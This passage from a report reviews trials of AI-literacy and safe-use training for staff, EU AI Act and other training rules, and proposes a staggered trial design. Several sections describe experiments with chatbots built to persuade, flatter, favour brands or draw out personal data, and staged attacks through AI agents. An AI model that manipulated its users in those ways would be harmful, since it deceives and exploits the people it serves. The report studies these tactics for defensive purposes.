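The 76 pupils who had attended the workshop accepted 51.5% of the incomplete prompts, against 66.7% for the 40 pupils who had not. After accepting one, they asked the chatbot a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, against 27.9% for the other pupils. Their final answers scored slightly higher, at 11.4 out of 20 against 10.3. They were not significantly better at telling complete prompts from incomplete ones, and Clerc and colleagues suggest that the workshop mainly helped pupils act on problems they noticed. That would fit the phishing research, where people who knew the rules often failed to apply them.

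However, the school assigned whole classes to the workshop according to the timetable, so the classes may have differed beforehand. The analysis also treats pupils in the same class as unrelated, which makes the results look more certain than they are. Another 27 pupils took the workshop but missed the test. The workshop did not cover checking facts against an outside source, the habit an employer would most want from someone relying on an AI summary.

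### Resisting persuasion by a chatbot

An AI tool can also steer its users, for example towards a product that its maker wants to sell. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, had 3,208 Americans talk with a chatbot instructed to change their minds on a political issue. Some of them, chosen at random, first read a four-sentence warning that such models can make mistakes, present one side of an issue, or be "prompted" to persuade.

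The opinions of people who were warned moved about 48% less (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%), a difference of only about two points on a 100-point scale. In the second of the two experiments, some people also learned which way the chatbot would argue, but this made no detectable difference. The warning came just before the conversation and the researchers measured opinions just after it, so the result supports a reminder at the moment of use more than an annual course.

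In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested a longer lesson on 274 American adults. It is a tutorial in which people play a language model in training. They predict the next word, imitate example answers and pick the reply that would earn the higher reward. The control group watched an 11-minute video on the history of AI. Everyone then talked to a chatbot that asked for a charity donation, tried to get money from them for no particular cause, or recommended hotels and promoted some as "featured".

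The odds of paying, or of choosing a promoted hotel, were 42% lower after the tutorial (odds ratio 0.58, interval 0.35 to 0.96). The interval only just excludes 1, so the benefit could be anywhere from large to negligible. The tutorial and the test took place in one sitting.

In a third experiment, Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (*AI Watchdog*, 2026) compared a briefing beforehand with warnings during the chat. They asked 150 people to plan a trip and to research a work presentation with a chatbot that used manipulative tactics, such as flattering the user or favouring a brand. Some people got a briefing on these tactics first, and others got an alert from a second program whenever it detected one. Half of each of these groups also had to type a response to the program's prompts. A control group got no help.

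The control group followed 71.7% of the recommendations the chatbot steered them towards. People who got plain alerts followed 53.7%. Those who also had to type a response followed 63.0%, which was not significantly different from the control group. Neither kind of briefing significantly reduced the share of these recommendations that people followed.

People resisted manipulation without being able to identify it. Participants had the option to flag manipulative replies, but 80% never did. The plain alerts were the only measure that worked, yet they did not make people significantly more aware of the manipulation, so a quiz on spotting it would have missed their effect.

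Orchinik and Rand found that a warning given beforehand clearly helped, while Poonsiriwong and colleagues found no benefit. Poonsiriwong and colleagues had only about 30 people per group, so they could easily have missed a moderate effect. The tasks also differed. The political chatbot argued for one position throughout, while the planning chatbot mixed manipulative replies with helpful ones, which is closer to ordinary work with an AI tool.

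### What trainees say they learned

Many evaluations of AI training measure only what people think of their own abilities. In *Critical Thinking with Generative AI* (2026), 14 people rated their AI skills before and after a short programme. Their average rating for applying AI rose from 36.6 to 53.0. Nearly every other rating rose too, but the one for resisting persuasion by AI stayed at about 25. The study had no control group, so it can't show whether people learned something or just wanted to report that they had.

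Such ratings seem to be poor evidence of how people behave. In the French school, pupils' answers to a questionnaire about AI were unrelated to how well they did on the problems (correlation 0.01). The Estonian students who read the lesson felt better informed about how to use ChatGPT wisely, but then rejected almost twice as many right answers as the others.

Knowledge tests are better than self-ratings, but they are less useful when few people take them. *AI Literacy Assessment Revisited* (2025) describes job training for AI users that included a quiz before and after each module. Because of a scheduling mishap, only three of the 13 trainees in the first round took the final test.

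People's intentions are easier to change than their behavior. *Are You Sure?* (2026) staged attacks on people through the AI agents they were using. In two of the groups, over 90% of those who noticed the attack said they would be more cautious in future, though people who notice an attack may be more careful to begin with. The study recommends a "security flight simulator" in which people learn from their failures. This is a form of embedded training, which did little against phishing.

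No trial seems to have taught people to keep confidential data out of a chatbot and then measured what they typed into it. *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (2025) gives reason to expect that a lesson on the risks would not be enough. Its researchers built chatbots that tried to draw personal information out of people, and found a significant gap between how aware people were of the privacy risks and how much they disclosed. The most effective chatbots shared something in return, which also made people less aware of the risk.

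### No test after a month

Only one of these trials took place among employees, and it measured the quality of their writing rather than safety. In *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration*, Farach, Cambon and colleagues (2026) ran a training day for 388 employees of the clothing retailer Gap. One group learned to treat Microsoft's Copilot assistant as a "thought partner", while the other got standard training on its features. An AI model then graded what people wrote. The best documents from the partnership group were somewhat better than the best from the other group, but the partnership group trained in the afternoon and the other in the morning, and the analysis of individual documents covers only 210 of the 388 people.

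| Trial | People | Lesson | Comparison group | What it measured | Last test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puppart and Aru | 36 students | Four-minute text | Short introduction | Accepting right and wrong answers | Same session |
| Clerc and colleagues | 116 pupils | Two-hour workshop | No workshop | Rejecting poor prompts, asking follow-up questions | Two days later |
| Orchinik and Rand | 3,208 adults | Four-sentence warning | No warning | Change of opinion | Same session |
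| Fan and colleagues | 274 adults | Role-play tutorial | Video on AI history | Paying, or choosing a promoted hotel | Same session |
| Poonsiriwong and colleagues | 150 adults | Briefing or alerts | No help | Following steered recommendations | Same session |
| Farach and colleagues | 388 employees | Partnership training | Standard tool training | Quality of documents, beliefs about AI | Same day |

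None of the six trials tested anyone a week or more after the training. They can show that a lesson works shortly afterward, but they can't be used to estimate how fast the effect fades.

*A Randomized Evaluation of the Impact of GenAI Training* describes a larger workplace trial, planned for August 2026 to June 2027, with more than 700 client managers in about 300 branches of a bank in Mexico and Spain. All the managers have access to AI tools, and those in randomly chosen branches also get a short, intensive course. The trial is meant to test whether training improves performance. If the bank also counted how often managers put client data into the wrong tool each month, the trial could provide the first measure of how quickly safe use at work fades after training.

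### How long lessons against misinformation last

The lessons most similar to safe-use training for AI tools, among those whose decay has been measured, teach people to recognise misleading claims. Many use a method psychologists call inoculation, which warns people that someone may try to mislead them, shows them a weakened example and explains the trick so that they recognise it later. Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*, ran five experiments with 11,759 people. They tested a text about a false claim on climate science, a game in which players spread made-up news, and a short video about emotional language.

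The table gives each lesson's effect compared with a control group, in standard deviations. The share of the immediate effect that remained is in brackets. The booster was a second lesson given after eight or nine days. For the video, the table shows the result of watching it again.

| Lesson | Straight after | 8–9 days | 29 days | 29 days, with a booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.74 | 0.38 (52%) | 0.28 (38%) | 0.48 (64%) |
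| Game | 0.78 | 0.24 (31%) | Not significant | Not significant |
| Video | 0.30 | – | 0.23 (78%) | 0.25 (85%) |

The text lost half of its effect in eight days and little more in the next three weeks, which matches the shape of Ebbinghaus's forgetting curve. If we force these results into an exponential decay formula, the time constant is about a week for the game, one month for the text and four months for the video. The time constants for the phishing courses were between 5.5 and 34 months. An AI course that faded like the text would have almost no effect left by the eleventh month.

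These figures are rough. The video's immediate effect was measured in 5,703 people and its later effect in 2,220. Maertens and colleagues also contradict themselves about how long it lasted. They write in the abstract that videos can stay effective for a month, but in the discussion that the effect lost significance within two weeks. The text may have looked strong because people were tested on the same claim the lesson had covered, whereas the game and the video were tested on posts people hadn't seen.

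With a booster, 64% of the text's effect remained, compared with 38% without one, but the difference between the two groups was not quite significant (p = 0.085). Recency may explain part of the difference, since the boosted group had its last lesson three weeks before the test and the other group had its last lesson four weeks before.

Nine days after the first video, some people saw a booster video that reviewed how to spot emotional language, while others saw one that only reminded them of the threat. At 29 days, the effect was 0.44 for those who reviewed the technique, 0.26 for those reminded of the threat, and 0.23 for those who had no booster. The effect of 0.44 was larger than the first video's effect on the day people watched it. People's scores on a memory test predicted the lasting effect much better than how motivated they felt did.

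This looks like the opposite of the Swiss phishing trial, where a stern warning that taught nothing halved repeat failures. The difference can be explained by how people were tested. Maertens and colleagues asked people to rate posts or say what they believed, so everyone was already paying attention and their results could differ only because of what they remembered. Staff in the Swiss trial had to become suspicious without being prompted. An employee checking an AI summary needs both memory and vigilance, so a refresher that only repeats the rules or only warns people would probably leave out one of them.

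Repeated boosters may extend the effect further. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement of the American Psychological Association, concludes that inoculation lasts at least a week, and up to three months or more with brief reminders. The studies mostly measured ratings and opinions, so they don't show how people behave at work.

### Learning to spot AI-generated faces

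Training people to recognise AI-generated pictures is closer to training them to recognise phishing, since both rely on visible cues. Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025) tested a lesson of about five minutes in *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*. Participants were shown common faults in computer-made faces, such as a tooth in the exact middle of the mouth or an odd hairline, and then judged ten practice faces with feedback. The participants, who were either ordinary people or "super-recognisers" with an exceptional ability to recognise faces, judged 80 real faces and 80 AI-generated ones in the test.

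| | AI faces caught, untrained | AI faces caught, trained | d′, untrained | d′, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 31% | 51% | −0.49 | −0.07 |
| Super-recognisers | 41% | 64% | 0.02 | 0.74 |

The lesson helped ordinary people catch 20 percentage points more of the AI-generated faces, but it only brought their ability to tell real faces from AI-generated ones up to chance. Without it, their d′ was below zero, meaning they called real faces fake more often than they did AI-generated ones. When Gray and colleagues showed a real and an AI-generated face side by side, trained ordinary people picked out the AI-generated one 48% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Only the super-recognisers learned to do this better than chance.

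Gray and colleagues recruited separate samples for the trained and untrained versions, so a selection effect may account for some of the gain. They tested participants only right after the lesson, so the study doesn't show how much of the gain lasted. Earlier results were mixed. According to Gray and colleagues, one study that gave feedback after every picture raised accuracy by about 10%, while another found no significant benefit from three kinds of training.

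This lesson may go out of date, like the advice to look for bad spelling in phishing emails. The faces came from StyleGAN3, the most advanced face generator when the researchers collected their data, and untrained people did worse on them than people in earlier studies did on faces from its predecessor.

### Lessons that make people doubt good answers

The Estonian lesson was more harmful than it looks from the percentages, because AI tools at work are usually right. If a chatbot gave 100 answers, five of them wrong, and employees behaved like the students, those without the lesson would accept 2.8 of the wrong answers and reject 18 of the right ones. Those with the lesson would accept 2.4 wrong answers instead of 2.8, but reject 35 right ones instead of 18. Employees would presumably trust a chatbot more if it were right this often, so the actual harm should be smaller, but general suspicion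 becomes a worse defence as errors become rarer.

Defenders of such training reply that a well-designed lesson teaches people to judge what to trust instead of just making them wary, and they have good evidence from misinformation research. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 33 experiments with 37,075 people, in which inoculation made people better at telling true from false without making them distrust everything. They also cite five studies in which a lesson on emotional manipulation taught people to recognise it, but improved their judgement of what was true only when paired with a reminder to think about accuracy.

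*A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) reports a similar result, as its title indicates. Researchers randomly assigned American adults to one of five conditions, which included an explanation of the strategies misinformation relies on, a simple reminder about accuracy, and no briefing. Participants then rated a mix of true and false claims. About 15% of people in the groups that read about strategies dropped out, compared with 8% in the others, but the researchers calculated that this could not reverse the direction of their main results.

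Evidence about AI tools themselves is more limited. Orchinik and Rand found that the warning lowered people's general trust in AI by less than one point out of 100, which could be chance. But they tested only chatbots instructed to persuade, so they don't know whether warned people would also have resisted a chatbot that was right. In Fan and colleagues' trial, trained people were less likely to be persuaded even when asked to donate to Save the Children.

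Among people who paid, trained people gave more to the charity than untrained people ($72 against $63) and less to the chatbot that requested money for nothing ($43 against $61). Fan and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the tutorial taught people to tell good requests from bad ones. However, the comparison excludes people who refused to pay, and the tutorial affected who refused, so a selection effect could produce the same pattern.

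Training can also make people overconfident. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) reports a four-week study in which people judged whether information was true, first alone, then with a chatbot's help, then alone again in the same session. They were about 21 percentage points more accurate with help, but their accuracy in the final unaided part of each session fell over the four weeks. MIT News reports that roughly a quarter of participants in a study of AI help with judging news felt they were improving even as their performance declined. A course in which staff practise with a chatbot tutor could have the same effect, and a satisfaction survey at the end would then make the course look successful.

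Trainers can guard against both harms by having staff practise on a mix of right and wrong answers and telling them each time whether they judged correctly. As in the phishing quizzes, trainers also need to count both kinds of mistake; otherwise the Estonian lesson would look like a modest success.

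## What laws and standards require of training for AI tools

Employers in the European Union must help their staff understand the AI tools they use, but they don't have to show that staff use them safely. The duty comes from Article 4 of the EU AI Act, which has applied since 2 February 2025 and concerns "AI literacy". The Act defines this as the skills, knowledge and understanding people need to use AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harm. By this definition, an employee who knows the rule against pasting client data into a chatbot but does it anyway is as literate as a colleague who follows the rule.

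### How Article 4 changed in 2026

The Act puts the duty on providers, who develop AI systems, and deployers, who use them in their work. An employer that buys a chatbot for its staff is a deployer. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) prints the old and new wording together. The original text required both groups to "take measures to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level" of AI literacy among their staff.

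In November 2025 the European Commission proposed removing this duty from companies. Its draft, quoted in William Fry's *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal Key AI Proposals* (2025), would only have required the Commission and national governments to encourage companies to train people. The European Parliament and Council, which adopt EU laws, kept the duty on companies but weakened it in their *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

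| Version of Article 4 | Who has the duty | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| Original, from February 2025 | Providers and deployers | Take measures to ensure, as best they can, that staff are sufficiently literate |
| Commission's proposal, November 2025 | The Commission and member states | Encourage providers and deployers to take such measures |
| Final text, from July 2026 | Providers and deployers | Take measures to support the development of literacy among staff |

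The proposal would have removed employers' duty, but the final text keeps a weaker version of it. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026), that text came into force on 27 July 2026. National authorities were due to start enforcing Article 4 about a week later, so they never had the chance to enforce the stronger version.

The new text adds that companies need not "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* (2026) describes this as a softer duty based on means. Under the original wording, an employer whose staff finished a course without learning that chatbots invent facts might have broken the law, unless it could show it had done its best. Now, running a reasonable course is probably enough. A lawyer could still argue that a course known to teach nothing doesn't support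 the development of literacy, but it's unclear whether this would succeed.

The European Parliament and Council attribute the change to the burden on companies, especially small ones, and to complaints that strict duties don't suit every kind of company. They refer to data on the burden, but not to any data on whether the original duty made people use AI more safely.

The duty in Article 4 covers staff, contractors and others who use AI on the employer's behalf. It can also cover companies outside the EU if people in the EU use the output. It is least clear about some of the riskiest use, such as an employee using a banned chatbot on their own phone. A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system "under its authority", and an employer could argue that this chatbot is not under its authority.

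### What the Commission accepts as proof

The most detailed official guidance is the European Commission's *AI Literacy*, a set of questions and answers from 2025. It gives no interval for repeating training. Employers don't have to measure what their staff know, and they don't need certificates. They can keep an internal record of training courses and other guidance.

The guidance is firmer about what training should cover. Employers should make sure that staff understand in general how AI works and which AI the organisation uses. Employers should also consider whether they develop AI or only use it, what risks their systems carry, and what each group of staff already knows. Even a company whose staff only use ChatGPT to write advertisements or translate text has to tell them about specific risks such as invented facts. Asking staff to read a tool's instructions will often not be enough.

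The Commission wrote all this for the original Article 4. The new duty is weaker, so employers are unlikely to need more proof than before. The Commission must also publish practical examples of how to comply, which could eventually change what employers regard as normal.

National authorities can impose penalties, which must be proportionate. The European Commission expects penalties to be more likely where there is proof that an incident happened because an employer had not trained or guided people properly. For most employers, then, training records will matter only after an incident. Paul, Weiss therefore advises businesses to document what they have done, keep training records and link the training to the AI systems they use.

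The last part of that advice could do the most for safety. Article 4 requires employers to take into account the context in which staff will use AI systems, and that context changes when, for example, the IT department gives a chatbot access to the support mailbox. An employer that took this seriously would train staff when their tools changed instead of waiting for the next yearly course.

### People who oversee high-risk systems

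The Act sets stricter rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that help select job applicants or score people's credit. Under Article 26, deployers must assign oversight of these systems to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Article 14 requires providers to design the systems so that these people can understand their limits, notice malfunctions, interpret their output, overrule them and stop them. The design must also enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations.

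Article 14 goes further for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must each confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control.

None of these duties applies yet. The European Parliament and Council postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. They cited delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

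The Act's oversight rules come closer to governing behaviour than Article 4 does, because they cover overruling a machine. But the Act sets no test of competence and no deadline for retraining overseers. The doctors in Pakistan would probably count as trained by any ordinary standard after their 20-hour course, yet flawed advice from ChatGPT still lowered their scores.

Article 26 could also give employers some evidence of behaviour, because deployers must keep the logs that a high-risk system generates for at least six months. If these logs include the overseers' decisions, an employer could check whether people overrule the system less often as time passes after training. But an employer that repeats the course once a year and keeps logs for only six months will have deleted the records from just after one course before the next begins. To track the change over the whole year, it would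 have to keep the logs for longer than the law requires.

### American and international rules on AI training

In the United States, the main rules on AI training apply to federal agencies. The AI Training Act of 2022 created a training programme for federal staff who buy and manage technology. It requires the government to update the programme at least every two years, measure how many people take part and collect their feedback, but not to check whether participants make better decisions about buying AI afterwards.

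An April 2025 memorandum from the White House's Office of Management and Budget requires federal agencies to train and assess people who operate "high-impact" AI, meaning AI that can affect someone's rights or safety. The training and assessment must be enough for them to interpret the system's output and act on it. The memorandum sets no fixed interval for repeating the training, and agencies decide what counts as enough.

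The AI Risk Management Framework, which the standards institute NIST published in 2023, is voluntary. Organisations that follow it train their staff and partners in managing AI risks, and define, assess and document how proficient the operators of an AI system are. The framework allows them to assess proficiency with a quiz or by checking how people handle real cases.

NIST's guidance on learning programmes for federal agencies, which covers AI tools among its topics for all staff, suggests metrics for measuring whether training has an effect. The metrics are only recommended, so an agency that counts only completed courses may be ignoring good advice without breaking a rule.

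ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, is also voluntary, but companies can pay an independent auditor to certify that they meet it. To meet it, a company must work out what competence people need if their work affects how well it manages AI, make sure they have it, and keep documents as evidence. Where it trains people to fill a gap, it must also evaluate whether the training worked. An auditor could refuse to accept a completion list as that evaluation, but would probably accept a quiz at the end of the course, since the standard doesn't require companies to observe people at work or evaluate the training months later.

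### Security rules that do set an interval

None of the AI rules sets how often an organisation must train its users, but some older security rules do. PCI DSS, the security standard for companies that handle payment cards, requires them to train all staff when they join and at least once every 12 months. Staff must also confirm every year that they have read and understood the security policy. Assessors check the training records and confirmations and interview some staff. Since March 2025, the training has had to cover phishing.

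American federal agencies have a similar rule. An Office of Personnel Management regulation requires all users of federal information systems to be "exposed to security awareness materials at least annually". Because the rule requires only exposure, a page that employees closed within seconds would arguably meet it.

The table compares the rules on who must train whom, how often, and with what proof.

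| Rule | Who trains whom | How often | Usual proof | Evidence of changed behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 4 | Providers and deployers train staff and others who use AI for them | No interval | Internal record | Not required |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 (from December 2027 at the earliest) | Deployers appoint trained overseers of high-risk systems | No interval | No set form | Not required |
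| US memorandum on federal use of AI | Agencies train operators of high-impact AI | No fixed interval | Agency's own assessment | Not specified |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework (voluntary) | Organisations train staff and partners | No interval | Own documents | Possible, through assessment of operators |
| ISO/IEC 42001 (voluntary) | Certified companies train people whose work affects AI | No interval | Documents showing competence | Must evaluate training, but by any method |
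| PCI DSS | Companies that handle card data train all personnel | On joining, then every 12 months | Records, confirmations and interviews | Not required |
| US federal security regulation | Agencies train all users of their systems | Every year | Completion records | Not required |

None of these rules requires an employer to show that people behave differently after training. ISO/IEC 42001 comes closest, but it applies only to companies that choose to adopt it.

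### How a duty to train becomes a yearly course

Suppose an assessor visits a company with 1,000 employees that takes card payments. To check the training rule, the assessor only needs to know whether each employee's last course was within the past 12 months. The company's training software can print that list in a minute, and if ten people are overdue, they can take the course the same week.

The company now has good reason to run the course exactly once a year, since running it more often costs money and adds nothing to the list. It also has reason to keep the course short, because every extra half hour takes 500 hours of paid work, and the list would look the same if the course taught half as much. An employee who fails the quiz leaves a gap in the list, so the company will want an easy quiz with unlimited attempts. The yearly course at UC San Diego Health is typical of this approach.

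Article 4 of the EU AI Act sets no interval for training, but many employers will probably train people on AI tools every year anyway. They already have software that assigns a security course and stores the dates, and adding a few screens to that course is the easiest way to produce a record of AI training. Lawyers' sensible advice to keep records also encourages this approach.

Rules that require everyone to take a course also make it harder to find out whether the course works. Because of such rules, the hospital had no untrained staff to compare with trained staff, and the financial technology firm had too few.

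### The case for completion records

Even a small company can meet a training duty that an assessor can check in an hour, and even a small regulator can enforce it. Replacing that duty with a behavioural target would be difficult. For example, an employer that had to meet a target click rate on phishing tests could send easier emails. A completion date is hard to dispute, although it doesn't measure how staff behave.

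The duty also sets a minimum level of training. Many people who use AI at work have had no training on it, and telling them for the first time that a chatbot can invent sources, or that a free account may keep what they type, is probably more useful than telling them a fifth time. The trials of security training mostly studied people who had presumably taken similar courses before, so the small effects they found are weak evidence against teaching beginners.

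Finally, training records help establish who is responsible for a mistake. With them, an employer can more easily show that it told a new employee whom to call after a mistake, or that an employee who claims never to have heard of a policy had confirmed reading it. This makes discipline and liability fairer, even if it doesn't prevent mistakes.

These are good arguments for training people when they start to use a tool, and for recording that it happened. They are much weaker arguments for repeating the training every year, because the main reason to repeat it is the auditor's convenience, and staff at the hospital clicked about as often eleven months after their course as they did soon after it.

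### What a completion record cannot prove

A training record shows that someone reached the end of a course on a certain day, but not that they paid attention, because the software may log a video as finished while the employee answers email in another window. A passed quiz is somewhat better evidence, but people can pass by retrying until they get the answers right.

The training record also can't show that the employee still knew the rule when the client's ticket arrived, or thought of it then. Even an accurate record can be out of date if the company's AI tools have changed since the course. An authority investigating a leak would need to know how staff were using the tool in the weeks before, which the date of a course wouldn't show.

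An employer that tests whether its training worked takes a legal risk. Suppose it finds that a third of its trained staff still paste client data into an unapproved chatbot. If it does nothing and a client later sues, the client's lawyers could use that result to show that the employer knew its training had failed. An employer that never tested anyone would have no such result, only a list of completed courses. The European Commission's view that sanctions are more likely where poor training caused an incident could strengthen the incentive not to test, though an employer that found a problem and fixed it should be in a stronger position than one that never looked. Authorities could reduce the risk by publicly treating an employer's own tests as evidence of good faith. Otherwise, a cautious legal department may prefer the list to a planted test, even though the test would show more.

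## A refresh schedule and a way of testing it for AI tools

An employer that has to keep records of completed training can still decide what training staff get between those records. The evidence favours a short course before anyone gets access to an AI tool, a brief reminder every four months, a lesson whenever the tool gains a new ability or an incident occurs, and a prompt just before a risky act. Nobody has tested this schedule as a whole, and some parts have much better support than others.

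In the table, "tested" means randomised trials found that something similar changed what people did. "Inferred" means the idea comes from research on a different task, and "guess" means nobody has measured it.

| Element | Time per person | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Course before access | 20 minutes, once | Inferred; the length is a guess |
| Reminder every four months | 5 minutes, three times a year | Inferred; the interval is a guess |
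| Lesson after a new ability or an incident | 5 minutes, perhaps once a year | Guess |
| Prompt at the point of use | A few seconds | Tested on emails and in one chatbot trial, not on confidential data |

The schedule starts with the course because many people who use AI at work have never had any training on it, and the trials that found small effects mostly studied staff who had probably taken similar courses. Twenty minutes should be enough to explain which tools may receive client data, how to check an answer against an independent source, what access an AI agent should never have, and whom to call after a mistake.

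This schedule uses four months only because staff at the German state office had lost about half of what they gained from their tutorial by the fourth month. Memory experiments suggest a first repeat after about a month, but nobody has compared intervals at work. Each reminder should tell people to watch for a rule and also have them practise it, because staff often fail to think of a rule they know.

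A lesson after a change deals with outdated rules, such as the rule against pasting tickets once a chatbot can read the support mailbox. Airport security already trains people when something changes, not only on a fixed date. *Aviation Security*, an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, reports that American airport screeners who have not screened for 15 consecutive days must retrain before they do it alone again. At nine airports, officers signed a binder to confirm that they had read a new procedure, but some told the auditors that this did not ensure they understood how to apply it. Staff should therefore try out the new feature in the lesson, not just acknowledge a memo.

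Warning prompts have the best evidence, since banners above suspicious emails cut clicks by almost two thirds. An AI tool should show a warning only when a filter detects something confidential, so that people don't get used to the warnings, and should show it before the text leaves the company.

### Yearly, monthly or less

The table compares the cost of three schedules for 10,000 staff. The last column is based on the formula for repeated training, with a gain that roughly halves every four months and the assumption that each session fully restores it.

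| Schedule | Minutes per person a year | Staff hours a year | Average share of the gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 40-minute course a year | 40 | 6,700 | 41% |
| The schedule above, first year | 40 | 6,700 | 71% |
| The schedule above, later years | 20 | 3,300 | 71% |
| Ten minutes every month | 120 | 20,000 | 91% |

The 71% figure is too high, because even the best reminder at the state office restored only about half of what people had lost. If every five-minute reminder did the same, the average would settle at about 47%. The proposed schedule would then protect people about as well as the yearly course and take half as much time in later years. Monthly training would take six times as long as the proposed schedule in those years, and no trial has shown that it works better in the workplace. Companies that must record yearly training, such as those that handle payment cards, could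 count one of the reminders if it covers what the rule requires.

There is also a case for less training than this. Suppose a 40-minute yearly course cuts the share of staff who do something unsafe with an AI tool in a given month from 10% to 8%. If the benefit lasted all year, the course would prevent 2,400 cases and take 2.8 hours of staff time for each one. If the benefit faded as in the first row of the table, it would prevent about 980 and take nearly seven hours for each. Most of these acts would have done no harm, so the employer might get more from a better filter.

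Following a rule can also take more staff time than teaching it. *To Do This Properly, You Need More Resources* (Brunken, Buckmann and colleagues, 2023) cites Cormac Herley's estimate that if people spent a minute a day checking web addresses, their time would cost about a hundred times as much as all phishing losses. Losses have changed since then, but the arithmetic is still useful. A rule that takes each of 10,000 employees one minute a day uses about 37,000 hours over 220 working days, more than five times as much as the 40-minute course. An employer that buys a tool with safe contract terms can drop some of its rules and save the time staff spend following them.

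Repeated training does seem worthwhile for some jobs. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* cites several studies in which airport screeners needed both initial and recurrent computer-based training to reach and keep a high level of detection. But screeners practise a difficult visual skill for a living. The closest office equivalent is someone who reviews an agent's work all day, and it makes sense to spend more on training that person than on training everybody.

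### Training people in random order

Most staff already have AI tools, so an employer can test a new course without taking anything away from them. The employer gives everyone a page of essential rules on the same day, then randomly assigns them to one of three training waves. Staff still waiting for the course are the control group. New staff take the course before they get access and are not part of the comparison.

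| Month | Wave 1 | Wave 2 | Wave 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Takes the course | Waiting | Waiting |
| 1 | Test, 1 month after the course | Test, waiting | Test, waiting |
| 3 | Test, 3 months after | Test, waiting | Test, waiting |
| 6 | Test, 6 months after | Test, then takes the course | Test, waiting |
| 12 | Test, 12 months after | Test, 6 months after | Test, then takes the course |

Statisticians call this a stepped wedge trial. Brown and Lilford (2006), in *The stepped wedge trial design*, define it as a rollout in which everyone eventually gets the new treatment, in random order. Most such trials randomise whole groups, such as hospital wards, but *Stepped wedge randomised controlled trials*, a review of the method, notes that individuals can be randomised too. Employers can easily do this because training software can assign each person a different date.

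The employer should compare trained staff with those still waiting for the course in the same month, rather than comparing one wave before and after its course, because a new filter or news of a leak could change everyone's behaviour in between.

Making people wait a year for safety training can be justified here. *Five questions to consider before conducting a stepped wedge trial* argues that delaying something just to measure it needs genuine doubt about whether it works, but that a staggered trial is a valid choice when the rollout has to be gradual anyway. Doubt is warranted because no trial has shown that a course on AI tools changes behaviour for more than two days, and the rollout has to be gradual because few employers can take 10,000 people off their work in the same week. People who are waiting still have the page of rules, so the trial measures only what the course adds to it.

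If wave 1 also gets reminders, the trial will show whether the whole schedule works, but not how fast the course wears off on its own. The employer can learn both by giving the reminders to a random half of the wave.

### How many people the trial needs

The number of people needed in each group depends on p₁, the share of untrained staff who do something unsafe in a month, and p₂, the share of trained staff who do:

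n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%. The 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference if it is real. For a fall from 10% to 8%, the part in square brackets is 0.09 + 0.0736 = 0.1636. Dividing that by 0.02² (0.0004) gives 409, and multiplying by 7.84 gives about 3,200.

| Untrained staff who do something unsafe | Trained staff who do | People needed in each group |
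|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 430 |
| 10% | 8% | 3,200 |
| 10% | 9% | 13,500 |

Detecting an effect half as large takes roughly four times as many people. An employer with 10,000 staff has about 3,300 in each wave, so it could detect a two-point benefit but would probably miss a one-point benefit.

Measuring how fast a benefit fades takes more people than showing that it exists. With waves of this size, the margin of error around the benefit would be about 1.2 points in the first month and 1.4 in the twelfth, when only one wave is still waiting. The trial could probably detect a drop in the benefit from five points to 2.5 over the year, but it couldn't detect a drop from two points to one.

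Running four tests also makes it more likely that at least one gives a "significant" result by chance, so the employer should write down in advance which test matters most. I would choose the twelve-month test, because it shows whether any of the training's effect remains when a yearly repeat is due or whether the repeat comes much too late.

If whole teams are trained together, trained staff are less likely to pass on what they learned to colleagues still waiting for training, but the test needs more people because members of a team tend to behave alike. The number needed is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the team size and ρ (the Greek letter rho) measures how alike team members are. With teams of 20 and a ρ of 0.05, the factor is 1.95, so the 3,200 becomes about 6,300. Baio, Copas and colleagues (2015), in *Sample size calculation for a stepped wedge trial*, explain that staggered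 trials of whole groups need their own calculations, so an employer that trains by team should ask a statistician.

### Organisations too small for a trial

An organisation with fewer than about 860 staff can't reliably detect even a fall from 10% to 5%. But twenty firms with 320 staff each have 6,400 people between them, enough to detect a fall from 10% to 8%. They would need to use the same course and definitions, and randomise staff within each firm so that differences between firms cancel out. A trade association or an insurer could run the trial and collect only the totals.

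Otherwise, small organisations should adopt what larger ones have tested and spend their own money on technical limits. *Human Factors in Cybersecurity in Icelandic Small and Medium-sized Enterprises* (2026) reports a survey in which more than two-thirds of respondents said their organisation offered no security awareness training. Costs and doubts about whether training works seem to be among the reasons. For firms of that size, a page of rules and an approved tool may be a reasonable substitute.

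### What to count

Each habit needs its own measure, with a numerator, a denominator and a source.

| Habit | Numerator | Denominator | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping confidential data out of AI tools | People with at least one prompt that the filter stopped | Everyone in the group | Data-loss filter |
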